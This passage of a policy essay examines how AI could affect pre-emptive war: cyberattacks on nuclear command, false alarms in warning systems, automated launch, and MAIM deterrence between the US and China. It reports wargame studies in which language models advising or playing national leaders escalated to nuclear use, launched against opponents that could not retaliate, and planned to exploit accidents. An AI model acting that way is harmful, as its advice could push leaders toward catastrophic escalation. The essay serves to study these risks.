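The time needed to build new military systems also protects the defender, though less than it first seems. Fearon points out that even a brilliant weapon design requires manufacturing, training and thousands of small decisions before an army can use it. A missile shield would take years to build, and rivals could watch the construction. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough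 AI lead could break out in two to five years, which would still give its rivals time to build decoys.

But submarines take a long time to build as well. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. The field would then make a century of progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had first deployed. The Navy could not redesign the whole fleet in that time, though it could add decoys or change where the submarines patrol.

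The fastest way to gain a new first-strike advantage would require building almost nothing. If AI suddenly became much better at reading images and signals that a state already collects, the state might learn where its rival's launchers were without the rival noticing. Winter-Levy accepts that temporary advantages of this kind could arise, especially if AI improves over weeks or months. In a partial precedent, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, when they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Pimpale adds that a secret 1983 study found that the new MX missiles might, on generous assumptions, have destroyed all 1,398 Soviet silos. The United States did not attempt a disarming strike, and Winter-Levy thinks it was never close to being capable of a complete one.

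Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it improved military capability suddenly and undermined rivals' nuclear deterrents. If the improvement were gradual, rivals could keep up.

However, some measures that would preserve deterrence could make a crisis worse. Fearon suggests that a state worried about perfect missile defence could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory. He cites Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025 as evidence that weapons can be smuggled. Ukrainian agents hid drones in cargo trucks near the bases and launched them using Russia's mobile phone network. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* reports Ukrainian assessments that the drones destroyed at least ten strategic bombers and damaged 41 aircraft in all. The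 raid also showed that bombers on the ground are still vulnerable to surprise attack, as they were in Wohlstetter's day. A hidden nuclear bomb might well deter an attack, but a government that found one in its capital would probably think an attack had begun.

### When destroying most of the weapons is enough

The chance to destroy only 90 per cent of an enemy's weapons should not tempt a state that is content with peace, but it might tempt one that believes war is inevitable. American governments have long planned to limit the damage from a nuclear war by destroying some of the enemy's weapons before they are launched. The argument for this, as Winter-Levy describes it, is that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Most academic theorists think this approach is pointless or dangerous.

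Suppose a leader expects to lose 50 cities (an invented number) if the enemy strikes first, and cares only about losing as few as possible.

| Cities lost after striking first | Striking first loses fewer cities if the chance of an enemy attack is above |
|---|---|
| 45 | 90% |
| 25 | 50% |
| 5 | 10% |

In every row the attacker is certain to lose cities if it strikes, so it would never attack an enemy it knew was peaceful. But in the bottom row, a fairly small fear of being attacked is enough to make it strike first. AI could therefore make pre-emption more tempting even if a perfect first strike remained impossible, and each side would know that the other faced the same temptation. Real leaders would also consider the people they would kill and the chance that the crisis might pass, which would raise these thresholds.

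Fearon comes to much the same conclusion. He thinks few leaders would plan a nuclear first strike just because AI had improved its chances of success, and that the greater risk is reciprocal fear in an intense crisis or the early stages of a war. He proposes making retaliatory forces harder to destroy, which would move a country from the bottom row of the table towards the top.

AI may increase the first-strike advantage more in conventional war than in nuclear war, because political leaders have less to fear from a weakened enemy's retaliation. American bases and ships in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and better targeting could help China disable them at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon guesses that AI will favour the defence in land war, because attackers have to cross open ground under more accurate fire. But even if invasion became harder, the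 side that fired first at the other's airfields might still gain an advantage.

### Cyberattack

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken a retaliatory force, and the hardest to assess. An attacker might blind early-warning systems or stop orders from reaching the missiles. The American nuclear command network contains more than 150 systems, so an attacker could look for a way in at many points.

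The damage would probably be temporary. Fearon argues that an attacker would have to follow up with a physical attack or overthrow the government before the victim restored its systems. Cutting communications may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if an attack killed its leaders.

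Secret access to a network also tends not to last. Suppose a defender has a 5 per cent chance each month of finding and removing an intruder. The intruder then has a 54 per cent chance of still being there after a year. If the attack needs access to ten separate networks, the chance that all ten are still open after a year is about 0.2 per cent. The attacker also cannot test its software on the real target, because a test might look like the start of a war.

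This fragility makes cyberattack a poor basis for a planned disarming strike, but it could make a crisis more dangerous. Defenders are likely to search their networks more carefully when war looks possible, and an attacker that expects to lose its access soon has a reason to use it before then, even if nothing else has changed. A government that discovers an intruder in its nuclear command network also cannot easily tell whether the intruder came to spy or to prepare an attack.

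Evidence from 2026 shows that AI can find software flaws, and Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as an example, but it does not show that this ability favours attackers of nuclear forces. The software's owner can also use AI to find flaws, and an attacker cannot use a flaw once the owner has fixed it. The owner can inspect its own systems in peacetime, while an attacker has to work from whatever it has learned about a secret network. But the owner must fix every serious flaw and an attacker may need only one, so much depends on how quickly armed forces install repairs. Even Pimpale, who is generally pessimistic about deterrence, thinks it unlikely that anyone could completely hack a launch-on-warning system, which is built to fire before enemy missiles land. He expects flaws to be more useful for confusing or delaying the response.

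Confusion can discourage a first strike or encourage one. Fearon notes that armed forces will have less confidence in any complicated operation if they suspect their networks are compromised, which might make both sides slower to attack. If only one side could find all the intruders in its own networks while disabling its opponent's networks, it could gain a large temporary advantage, but he does not know whether that is realistic. If both sides had equally good AI, he thinks the net effect would be unclear.

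### Acting on an advantage that does not exist

Van Evera found that leaders believed they had a first-strike advantage much more often than they actually had one. AI could add to these mistakes, because its abilities are hard to measure and nobody can test a disarming strike. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Most presidents would probably hesitate, but one who already expected war within hours might be more willing to believe it.

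A false belief can do harm even if the attacker does not hold it. In the earlier table, the attacker has a 33 per cent chance of destroying all 110 weapons. Those odds are far too low for an attacker that is content with peace, but the other side would hardly feel safe with a one in three chance of losing its whole deterrent. The same uncertainty can therefore discourage a potential attacker and still frighten its target. The Modern War Institute essay likewise suggests that doubt about the nuclear balance could reduce the temptation to strike first but also encourage arms racing and more aggressive spying.

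Russia has already reacted to a threat that was mostly in the future. Fearon thinks its worries about American missile defence helped to produce Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel long distances. Yet the 44 American interceptors could have stopped at most a tiny part of a Russian attack. Russian planners may have feared what the system would become, or they may have used it to justify a weapon they already wanted.

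*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike but warns that even unjustified fears of one could make states quick to launch an attack in a crisis. Some precautions would have that effect directly. Governments that believe AI could disable their command systems may reduce the number of steps needed to launch a counterattack, according to Fakti.bg's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a summary of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's work. They may also let more junior officers give the order, which makes retaliation more certain and an unauthorised launch more likely.

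## How faster decisions and automation affect the risk

Leaders who expected an attack have usually had time to consider whether to strike first. Eshkol waited more than two weeks in 1967, and Meir had about half a day in 1973. The worry that AI will take this time away by speeding up war combines three separate changes: attacks may arrive sooner, governments may process warnings faster, and governments may let machines make decisions that people used to make.

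### How much time is left for deciding

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. A government that wants to launch its own missiles before the enemy's land must check the warning and send the order within that time. The table uses invented numbers, in minutes.

| | Attack arrives after | Checking the warning | Sending the order | Left for deciding |
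|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow attack, slow checks | 30 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Fast attack, slow checks | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Fast attack, fast checks | 15 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Slow attack, fast checks | 30 | 2 | 3 | 25 |

Faster attacks leave leaders less time to decide, but faster processing gives them more, as long as they use the minutes saved to think. If a machine makes the decision, people have no time to hold back, however fast the attack or the processing is.

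Faster attacks also matter much less to a government whose weapons can survive them, since it can decide how to respond after the missiles land. In 1967 and 1973, most of the waiting came before any weapon was in the air, while leaders argued about what the enemy's troops were doing. Faster missiles would not have ended those arguments, but a machine would have if it had authority to strike when enemy forces reached a certain level of readiness.

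Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to speed up the automation of warfare and perhaps lead governments to hand decisions about launching nuclear weapons to automated systems. They think handing over these decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. These states may well have the least time to decide, because their weapons are the least likely to survive an attack.

Their precedent is Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to take the last step. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, later argued that it made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who knew that retaliation would follow their deaths could wait out an unclear warning. Automatic retaliation after warheads have landed can therefore give leaders more time, whereas automatic launch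 on a warning leaves them none and depends for its safety on the warning being reliable.

### Why most alarms are false

A very accurate warning system can still give mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that one alert period in 10,000 contains a real attack, and that a system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the periods without one. In a million periods, it would detect 99 of the 100 attacks and give about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be genuine.

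Detecting more attacks would barely change this. Even if a system never missed an attack, only 9.1 per cent of its alarms would be genuine, because nearly all the alarms come from periods without an attack. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would raise that share to 50 per cent.

AI could help most by comparing different kinds of evidence. If two systems like this one make their mistakes independently, and the government counts only alarms that both give, 99 per cent of those alarms are genuine. But if the same AI software interprets both sets of data, and a fault in it sets off both alarms in one period in 10,000, the figure falls back to about 49 per cent. An enemy or a third party might also learn to fool the software. Rendall and colleagues note that today's most advanced models are vulnerable to manipulation.

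How leaders interpret an alarm also depends on how likely they already think an attack is. If they believe that one period in 100 contains an attack, they will judge an alarm from the original system 91 per cent likely to be genuine. If the true figure is still one in 10,000, the actual probability is 9 per cent. A frightened government can therefore greatly overestimate the chance that an alarm is genuine, even if it understands its equipment perfectly.

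A warning system is also useful when it raises no alarm. In a crisis where one period in 100 contains an attack, the absence of an alarm lowers the chance that an attack is under way to about one in 10,000. Better detection would lower it further, which gives nervous leaders a good reason to keep waiting.

But greater accuracy can also make them quicker to fire. Suppose a leader will launch only if an alarm is at least 80 per cent likely to be real. The next table keeps detection at 99 per cent.

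| False-alarm rate | False alarms in a million periods | Chance that an alarm is genuine | What the leader does | Mistaken launches in a million periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% | Waits | 0 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% | Waits | 0 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% | Launches | 10 |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 99% | Launches | 1 |

The leader ignores the worst system, so its thousand false alarms start no wars. The third system gives ten false alarms, and the leader acts on all of them, starting ten wars. In Schelling's warning-system model, better equipment could increase the risk of war because its owner changed the settings. Here the settings stay the same, and the danger comes from the leader's justified trust in the system.

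That trust might be misplaced in practice, because very low false-alarm rates are hard to verify. If each period lasts an hour, a rate of 0.001 per cent means about one false alarm every eleven years. Engineers would probably replace the software before they had counted enough false alarms to know the true rate.

### The false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, the latter without him aboard. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes.

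On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American screens show a changing number of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors again showed no attack.

The Soviet warning system failed in a different way on 26 September 1983, when a satellite reported one American missile launch and then four more. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false, though he was far from certain. He distrusted the new system and thought a real attack would involve many more than five missiles. Ground radar later detected no missiles.

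An automatic response linked to the screens would have fired in 1979 and 1980, and one linked to the satellite could have fired in 1983. But a rule requiring satellites and radar to agree would have prevented a launch all three times. A machine can also check a second source, and faster than people can. The rule delays a response, though, because ground radar cannot detect a missile until it has risen above the horizon, well into its flight. A government in a hurry would be tempted to drop the rule.

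The people involved also noticed things that a rule might have left out, such as the changing numbers in 1980. Petrov's argument about the number of missiles was sensible, but it would have failed against an enemy that began by firing a few accurate missiles at the leadership. The three cases are good evidence for pausing and checking a second source, but weaker evidence that human judgement will always be better than a machine's.

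### Language models as national leaders

A government that keeps people in charge of its weapons may still ask an AI system what to do with them. Researchers have studied this by having large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders in a crisis. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested five models that are now obsolete. All five tended to escalate, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

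The most detailed study of more recent models is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), in which the strategist Kenneth Payne ran 21 games between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. In each game, the two players led invented nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. The games covered seven kinds of crisis and lasted 329 turns in total.

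In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time and had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. For the nuclear options, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would make the action more severe than the one chosen. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

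In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level Payne calls tactical nuclear use. The table shows how often each model reached the main levels in its 14 games.

| Model | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 game, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 2 games, both through accidents |

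The first column somewhat overstates the use of weapons, because it also counts threats to destroy cities, which rank above a tactical strike on the scale. The results are still alarming. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

### Whether the models struck out of fear

In one of Payne's scenarios, each side read a briefing that said the enemy might launch within hours, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that whoever hesitated would be annihilated. Gemini chose all-out war by the fourth turn, arguing that the window for pre-emptive action was closing. Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions, reasoning that the intelligence might be wrong and that acting on it could cause the attack it feared. Gemini's choice looks like pre-emption, but the briefing had already presented pre-emption as the only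 way to survive.

Elsewhere the models mostly gave other reasons, such as protecting their credibility, recovering territory or winning before time ran out. GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline. The highest level of escalation it typically reached rose from moving nuclear weapons forward to a level above threatening the enemy's cities. In one game it wrote that the alternative to using nuclear weapons was "certain strategic defeat". This is more like a losing side's gamble than fear of a first strike, and it fits Jervis's point that a state expecting its position to collapse has less reason to hold back.

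The scoring encouraged such gambles. In each turn, the side that had escalated further generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. A player that wanted to win therefore had a reason to escalate even against a peaceful opponent.

A cleaner test removes the fear altogether. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. Touchent told the models that the leadership expected to win, and left civilians and morality out of the prompt. Even when their side was already certain to win, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 each launched in all 30 runs in English, while Claude Opus 4.6 never launched. In the button experiments, people hardly ever struck a stranger who could not strike back, though they were under no orders to win.

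Fear and gain are harder to separate as motives in Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026). Four language models played 320 games in which each side repeatedly chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The payoffs were ordered as in the prisoner's dilemma, with attacking a peaceful opponent as the best outcome. In the basic version, 65 per cent of games ended in an attack, nearly always in the first round. About 28 per cent of the models' recorded reasons were precautionary or pre-emptive.

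When the models could send each other messages, the share of games with an attack fell to 42.5 per cent. Games in which both sides attacked at once fell from 27 to 7 out of 80, while the number in which only one side attacked barely changed, from 25 to 27. We would expect this if talking reduced fear but did little about greed, though a lone attacker may also have been afraid. One copy of GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack a round in advance, which would have removed the advantage of surprise if both had kept to it.

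These experiments show that language models can reproduce the reasoning behind pre-emption, especially when the instructions include it, but not that fear was the main reason for the high rates of nuclear use.

### From a game to real advice

The rates vary widely with the set-up. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, is the largest study so far. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

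GPT-5.2 took part in all three nuclear studies. It launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version of Touchent's game, reached the tactical level in 64 per cent of Payne's games and chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. These figures are not directly comparable, because a whole game offers many more chances to use a weapon than a single question does. None of them shows how often the model would recommend a nuclear strike to a president.

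Small changes to a prompt also affect how likely a model is to escalate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs when Touchent told it to reason in English, and in 37 per cent when the same English prompt told it to reason in Japanese. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the 2024 study with a small model from the company Mistral. They cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent just by telling it to think about ways to de-escalate. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result is encouraging for careful users, but a short instruction could probably also make such a model escalate more.

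Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. For three of the eight models, nuclear threats or nuclear use then made up a larger share of answers, by 4 to 8 percentage points. A leader who already fears an attack is likely to describe the situation in such terms when asking a model for advice, and may then take the answer as independent confirmation of that fear.

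The answers were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question about escalation five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Advice from such a model could push a government either way by chance, unless officials asked several times and noticed that the answers differed.

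None of these experiments measured what people do with the advice. Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what a real adviser might suggest, such as asking for more information or contacting the enemy privately. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Payne's 21 games are too few for firm conclusions about any one model, and newer models have replaced the ones he used. The studies are better at revealing weaknesses that governments should test for than at predicting how a particular system would respond in a real crisis.

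### Promises to keep people in control

According to Jensen and colleagues, all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi jointly made the same promise in November 2024.

Two years later the United States described a broader agreement. On 20 November 2026, after President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that the technology should not be autonomous in major military actions (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

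Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Keeping humans "involved" could mean that a general weighs the evidence for an hour, or that an officer has thirty seconds to approve a machine's recommendation.

The promises address only one of the three effects of speed. They rule out letting a machine make the final decision, but they don't prevent faster attacks or stop AI from interpreting the warnings and drafting the options. A rival also cannot check whether a government is keeping its promise, since software that waits for a person's approval could look the same from outside as software that doesn't. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit. The promises are still useful inside a government, where officials can cite them against a plan to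 automate a launch.

The two countries had taken a more practical step in September, during Xi's visit to Washington. They agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due in November, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

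Payne's games show how such a channel could be useful. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of them, and the other side saw only an unexplained escalation. The models could have said publicly that it was a mistake, but some planned to exploit the confusion instead. A government whose AI system had done something dangerous without orders would have a strong reason to use the channel to tell its rival. The message would have to arrive before the rival responded, which might leave only minutes.

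A government's claim that its attack was an accident would also have to be believable, because a government that had attacked on purpose would be just as keen to make that claim. The two sides would therefore need to agree in peacetime on what evidence to exchange, such as records of the orders an automated system had received, and on how each could check it.

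## Hidden AI progress and the fear of a rival's decisive lead

A government would find it much harder to prove that it was not secretly building superintelligence than to prove that an attack had been an accident. A rival that could not rule out a secret project might attack to stop it.

Suppose A is ahead in AI and B thinks A will soon have a decisive lead, meaning an advantage large enough to dominate or disarm its rivals. B could bomb A's data centres, where companies train and run their models. This would be a preventive attack, because B would be responding to the strength it expects A to gain. Katzke and Futerman, like many writers on AI, call it pre-emptive. The word would fit only if B believed that A was days or weeks from superintelligence and would attack as soon as it was ready.

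### How a preventive threat can lead to pre-emption

B's preventive motive can still give A a pre-emptive one. B prepares for a possible attack on A by spying on its laboratories, hiding malicious software in its power grid and assigning missiles to its largest data centres. A finds out about some of this but cannot tell whether B has decided to attack. If A comes to believe that an attack is imminent and that it would do better to disable B's missiles and networks first, it has a reason to pre-empt. B can work this out, and then has to fear an imminent attack as well as A's future strength, which gives B a pre-emptive motive too.

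*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, describes a similar spiral. Each side expects the other to attack if it thinks superintelligence is near, and expects to lose if that happens, so each wants to attack first.

The last step is the weakest. Bombing B's data centres would not protect A's, because B could fire its missiles without them. A would have to attack the missiles, which is about the most dangerous thing one can do to a nuclear power. A also has less to lose than a country whose only deterrent is a row of exposed bombers, because it would still have its nuclear weapons and could rebuild its data centres. The fear is probably strongest when both sides are close to superintelligence, because the side that lost its data centres might then lose the race as well.

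A could also respond without attacking, by protecting its project or hurrying to finish it. But B would then see its chance to attack running out, which would strengthen its original preventive motive.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed turning this danger into a kind of deterrence. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

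"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state racing to superintelligence threatens every other state's survival. If it keeps control of the AI, it can dominate them, and if it loses control, the AI may endanger them. The paper therefore predicts that rivals will sabotage the project, at first by secretly disrupting the long computations that train a new model, and if necessary by destroying data centres. A government that expects this has much less to gain from a bid for dominance.

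MAIM threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before it produces a decisive lead, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attacker afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. They think today's AI projects are easy to sabotage. The data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that their owners cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

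Threats of this kind could easily cause the war that they are meant to prevent, so the proposal includes several measures to make them more stable:

- States would tie their threats to specific activities, above all an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people.
- They would begin with minor sabotage and escalate gradually, so that a rival could stop before anyone fired a missile.
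- They would keep talking about which projects they would not tolerate.
- They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people.
- They would avoid heavy protection of their AI projects, which a rival might take as preparation for a bid for dominance.
- They would let each other check what their data centres were doing.

Wohlstetter and Schelling recommended the opposite of the fifth measure for nuclear forces. A rival that has no plans to attack need not fear a protected bomber, but a protected project to build superintelligence could end with its owner dominating everyone.

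### Whether the threat would deter

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well try.

Some invented numbers show when this objection holds. Suppose a project costs 20 and superintelligence is worth 100 to the state that gets it. If sabotage only ends the project, the state should try whenever its chance of success is above 20 per cent, so to deter it, a rival must be able to stop the project at least 80 per cent of the time. If sabotage also does 60 worth of other damage, for example by wrecking the power grid, a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project is enough. Threatening a more destructive attack deters better, but such an attack is also more likely to start a war.

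In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists what China might do to stop an American project, from mildest to most severe. It could launch cyberattacks, secretly hire criminals to cut cables, assassinate researchers, fire conventional missiles, use tactical nuclear weapons or explode a nuclear weapon high above the United States to burn out its electronics. Delaney thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. An American project could most easily survive the steps China would be most willing to take.

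The RAND critics doubt that anything short of nuclear weapons would stop a rival's AI progress. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that an attacker would have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other country. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the victim could rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere. They also note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so even a fairly mild attack would be risky.

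However, an attack might be worthwhile even if it only delays a project. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in April 2025. If the gap is that small, a six-month delay is enough for the country behind to catch up. Delaney also uses a six-month delay as the test of whether sabotage has worked.

Delaney also guesses that the whole argument has about a 25 per cent chance of holding. This figure multiplies three guesses: a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be left almost powerless if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that China would then act and delay American progress by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. The same guesses imply a 17 per cent chance that China would attack and the United States would not back down. That is a large risk for a policy meant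 to bring stability, though the numbers are only one researcher's guesses.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threats could be useful even if they did not stop a determined state. The state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it refused all talks and kept going despite minor sabotage, its rivals would at least know what it wanted. This is a reasonable case for mild steps such as minor sabotage, but it does little to show that threats of severe ones would be credible.

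### What a rival can see

Wildeford and Delaney compared MAIM with seven features that they think made nuclear deterrence work. They judged four missing and three doubtful. One of the missing features is a clear red line. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and a state could move towards superintelligence without any single step seeming to justify a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is such a line, and that deterrence doesn't need an exact one. The United States has never defined how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. Delaney gives a similar example from Europe. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its jets, but it is more careful than it would be if it knew that nobody would fire.

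A vague threat may well discourage a state from racing. It is less helpful to a state that wants to know whether it is about to be attacked, because the state cannot tell how close it is to what would trigger an attack. Fully automated research is also hard to detect. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering, so the change from helping researchers to replacing them may be gradual, and the data centre would look the same from a satellite before and after.

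AI Frontiers gives several more reasons why governments may misjudge a rival's progress. They can count chips and photograph buildings, but new algorithms, model designs and ways of using data may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, built with far less computing infrastructure than leading American models needed. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. At least a dozen American laboratories work on advanced models, many at more than one site. A breakthrough could also come and go between two intelligence reports.

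A laboratory will try to keep out even spies who only want to measure its progress, because they could probably steal its work as well. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to spread false information that makes its AI look worse than it is. If a rival discovers the deception, it will have even less reason to believe an honest report of slow progress.

American officials could misjudge China's AI progress in two ways. They might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was surging ahead, and sabotage what was really a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a powerful new model design until it was too late to respond. As with Schelling's radar operator, guarding against missing a real threat makes acting on a false alarm more likely.

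Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but say it would do so in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They think most forecasts give rivals months or years to respond to a recursion. They are right that the danger exists without their policy, but the policy could add to it, because both sides would have attack plans ready and would be looking for reasons to use them. Mazarr and the other RAND critics warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that the nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be able to.

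### Attacking a rival that has done nothing

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro showed in *Known Unknowns* (2014) how hidden arming can lead to war. If a state can see whether its rival is arming, the threat of preventive war deters the rival from doing so, and there is no war. If it cannot see, the rival may arm in secret and reveal its new strength only when it is too late to stop. Knowing this, the first state may attack without conclusive evidence, even though its rival may not have been arming.

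A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this happens. A decides secretly whether to race for superintelligence. A gives up 40 to race and gains 100 if B doesn't stop it. B loses 100 if A succeeds. B can end any project by attacking, but it loses 20 by attacking even if there is no project.

B will attack if it detects a project. If it detects nothing, it should attack only if it thinks A is more than 20 per cent likely to be racing. When detection is unlikely, neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If B never attacked without evidence, A would race, and if A always raced, B would always attack. In the only equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its strategy.

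| Chance that B detects a secret project | Chance that A races | Chance that B attacks after detecting nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% |

In the first two rows, four out of five attacks launched without evidence hit a rival that is not racing. In the last row, the threat of attack deters A from racing, and nobody attacks. With these numbers, B's monitoring only needs a better than 60 per cent chance of detecting a race to deter A.

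But B must detect a larger share of secret projects when the prize is larger. If superintelligence were worth 1,000 to A instead of 100, B would need to detect more than 96 per cent of them. People who think superintelligence would bring world domination should therefore expect ordinary spying to be far too weak to keep the peace.

Debs and Monteiro also found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming. In the example, if an attack cost B only 10, A would race less often, and nine out of ten attacks without evidence would be mistakes. Their main historical case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States was far stronger than Iraq, went to war on ambiguous evidence, and afterwards found no active nuclear weapons programme.

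Even an innocent A faces a 20 per cent chance of attack in the table's middle row. By Schelling's rule, that chance is enough to make A strike first if its h is above 0.8. B's mistaken preventive fear could therefore give A good reason to fear an attack and pre-empt it.

### When doubt restrains an attacker

Uncertainty can also hold an attacker back. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Wildeford and Delaney add that leaders would have to be very confident that superintelligence was close and decisive before attacking, and that they might never be that confident.

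In the example, suppose B thinks an attack has only an even chance of ending the project. Attacking without evidence is then worthwhile only if the chance that A is racing is above 40 per cent, up from 20. This makes B more cautious, but A can also calculate that, even if B were certain to attack, racing would give it a half chance of winning 100. That chance is worth 50 and racing costs 40, so A would race. B would expect this and attack. Doubt about whether an attack would work therefore restrains B only if it doesn't also encourage A to race.

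Doubt about how strong AI will be is more reassuring, because it can restrain both sides. If neither A nor B is convinced that superintelligence would be decisive, A has less reason to race and B less reason to attack. Mazarr thinks this is roughly the present situation. American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

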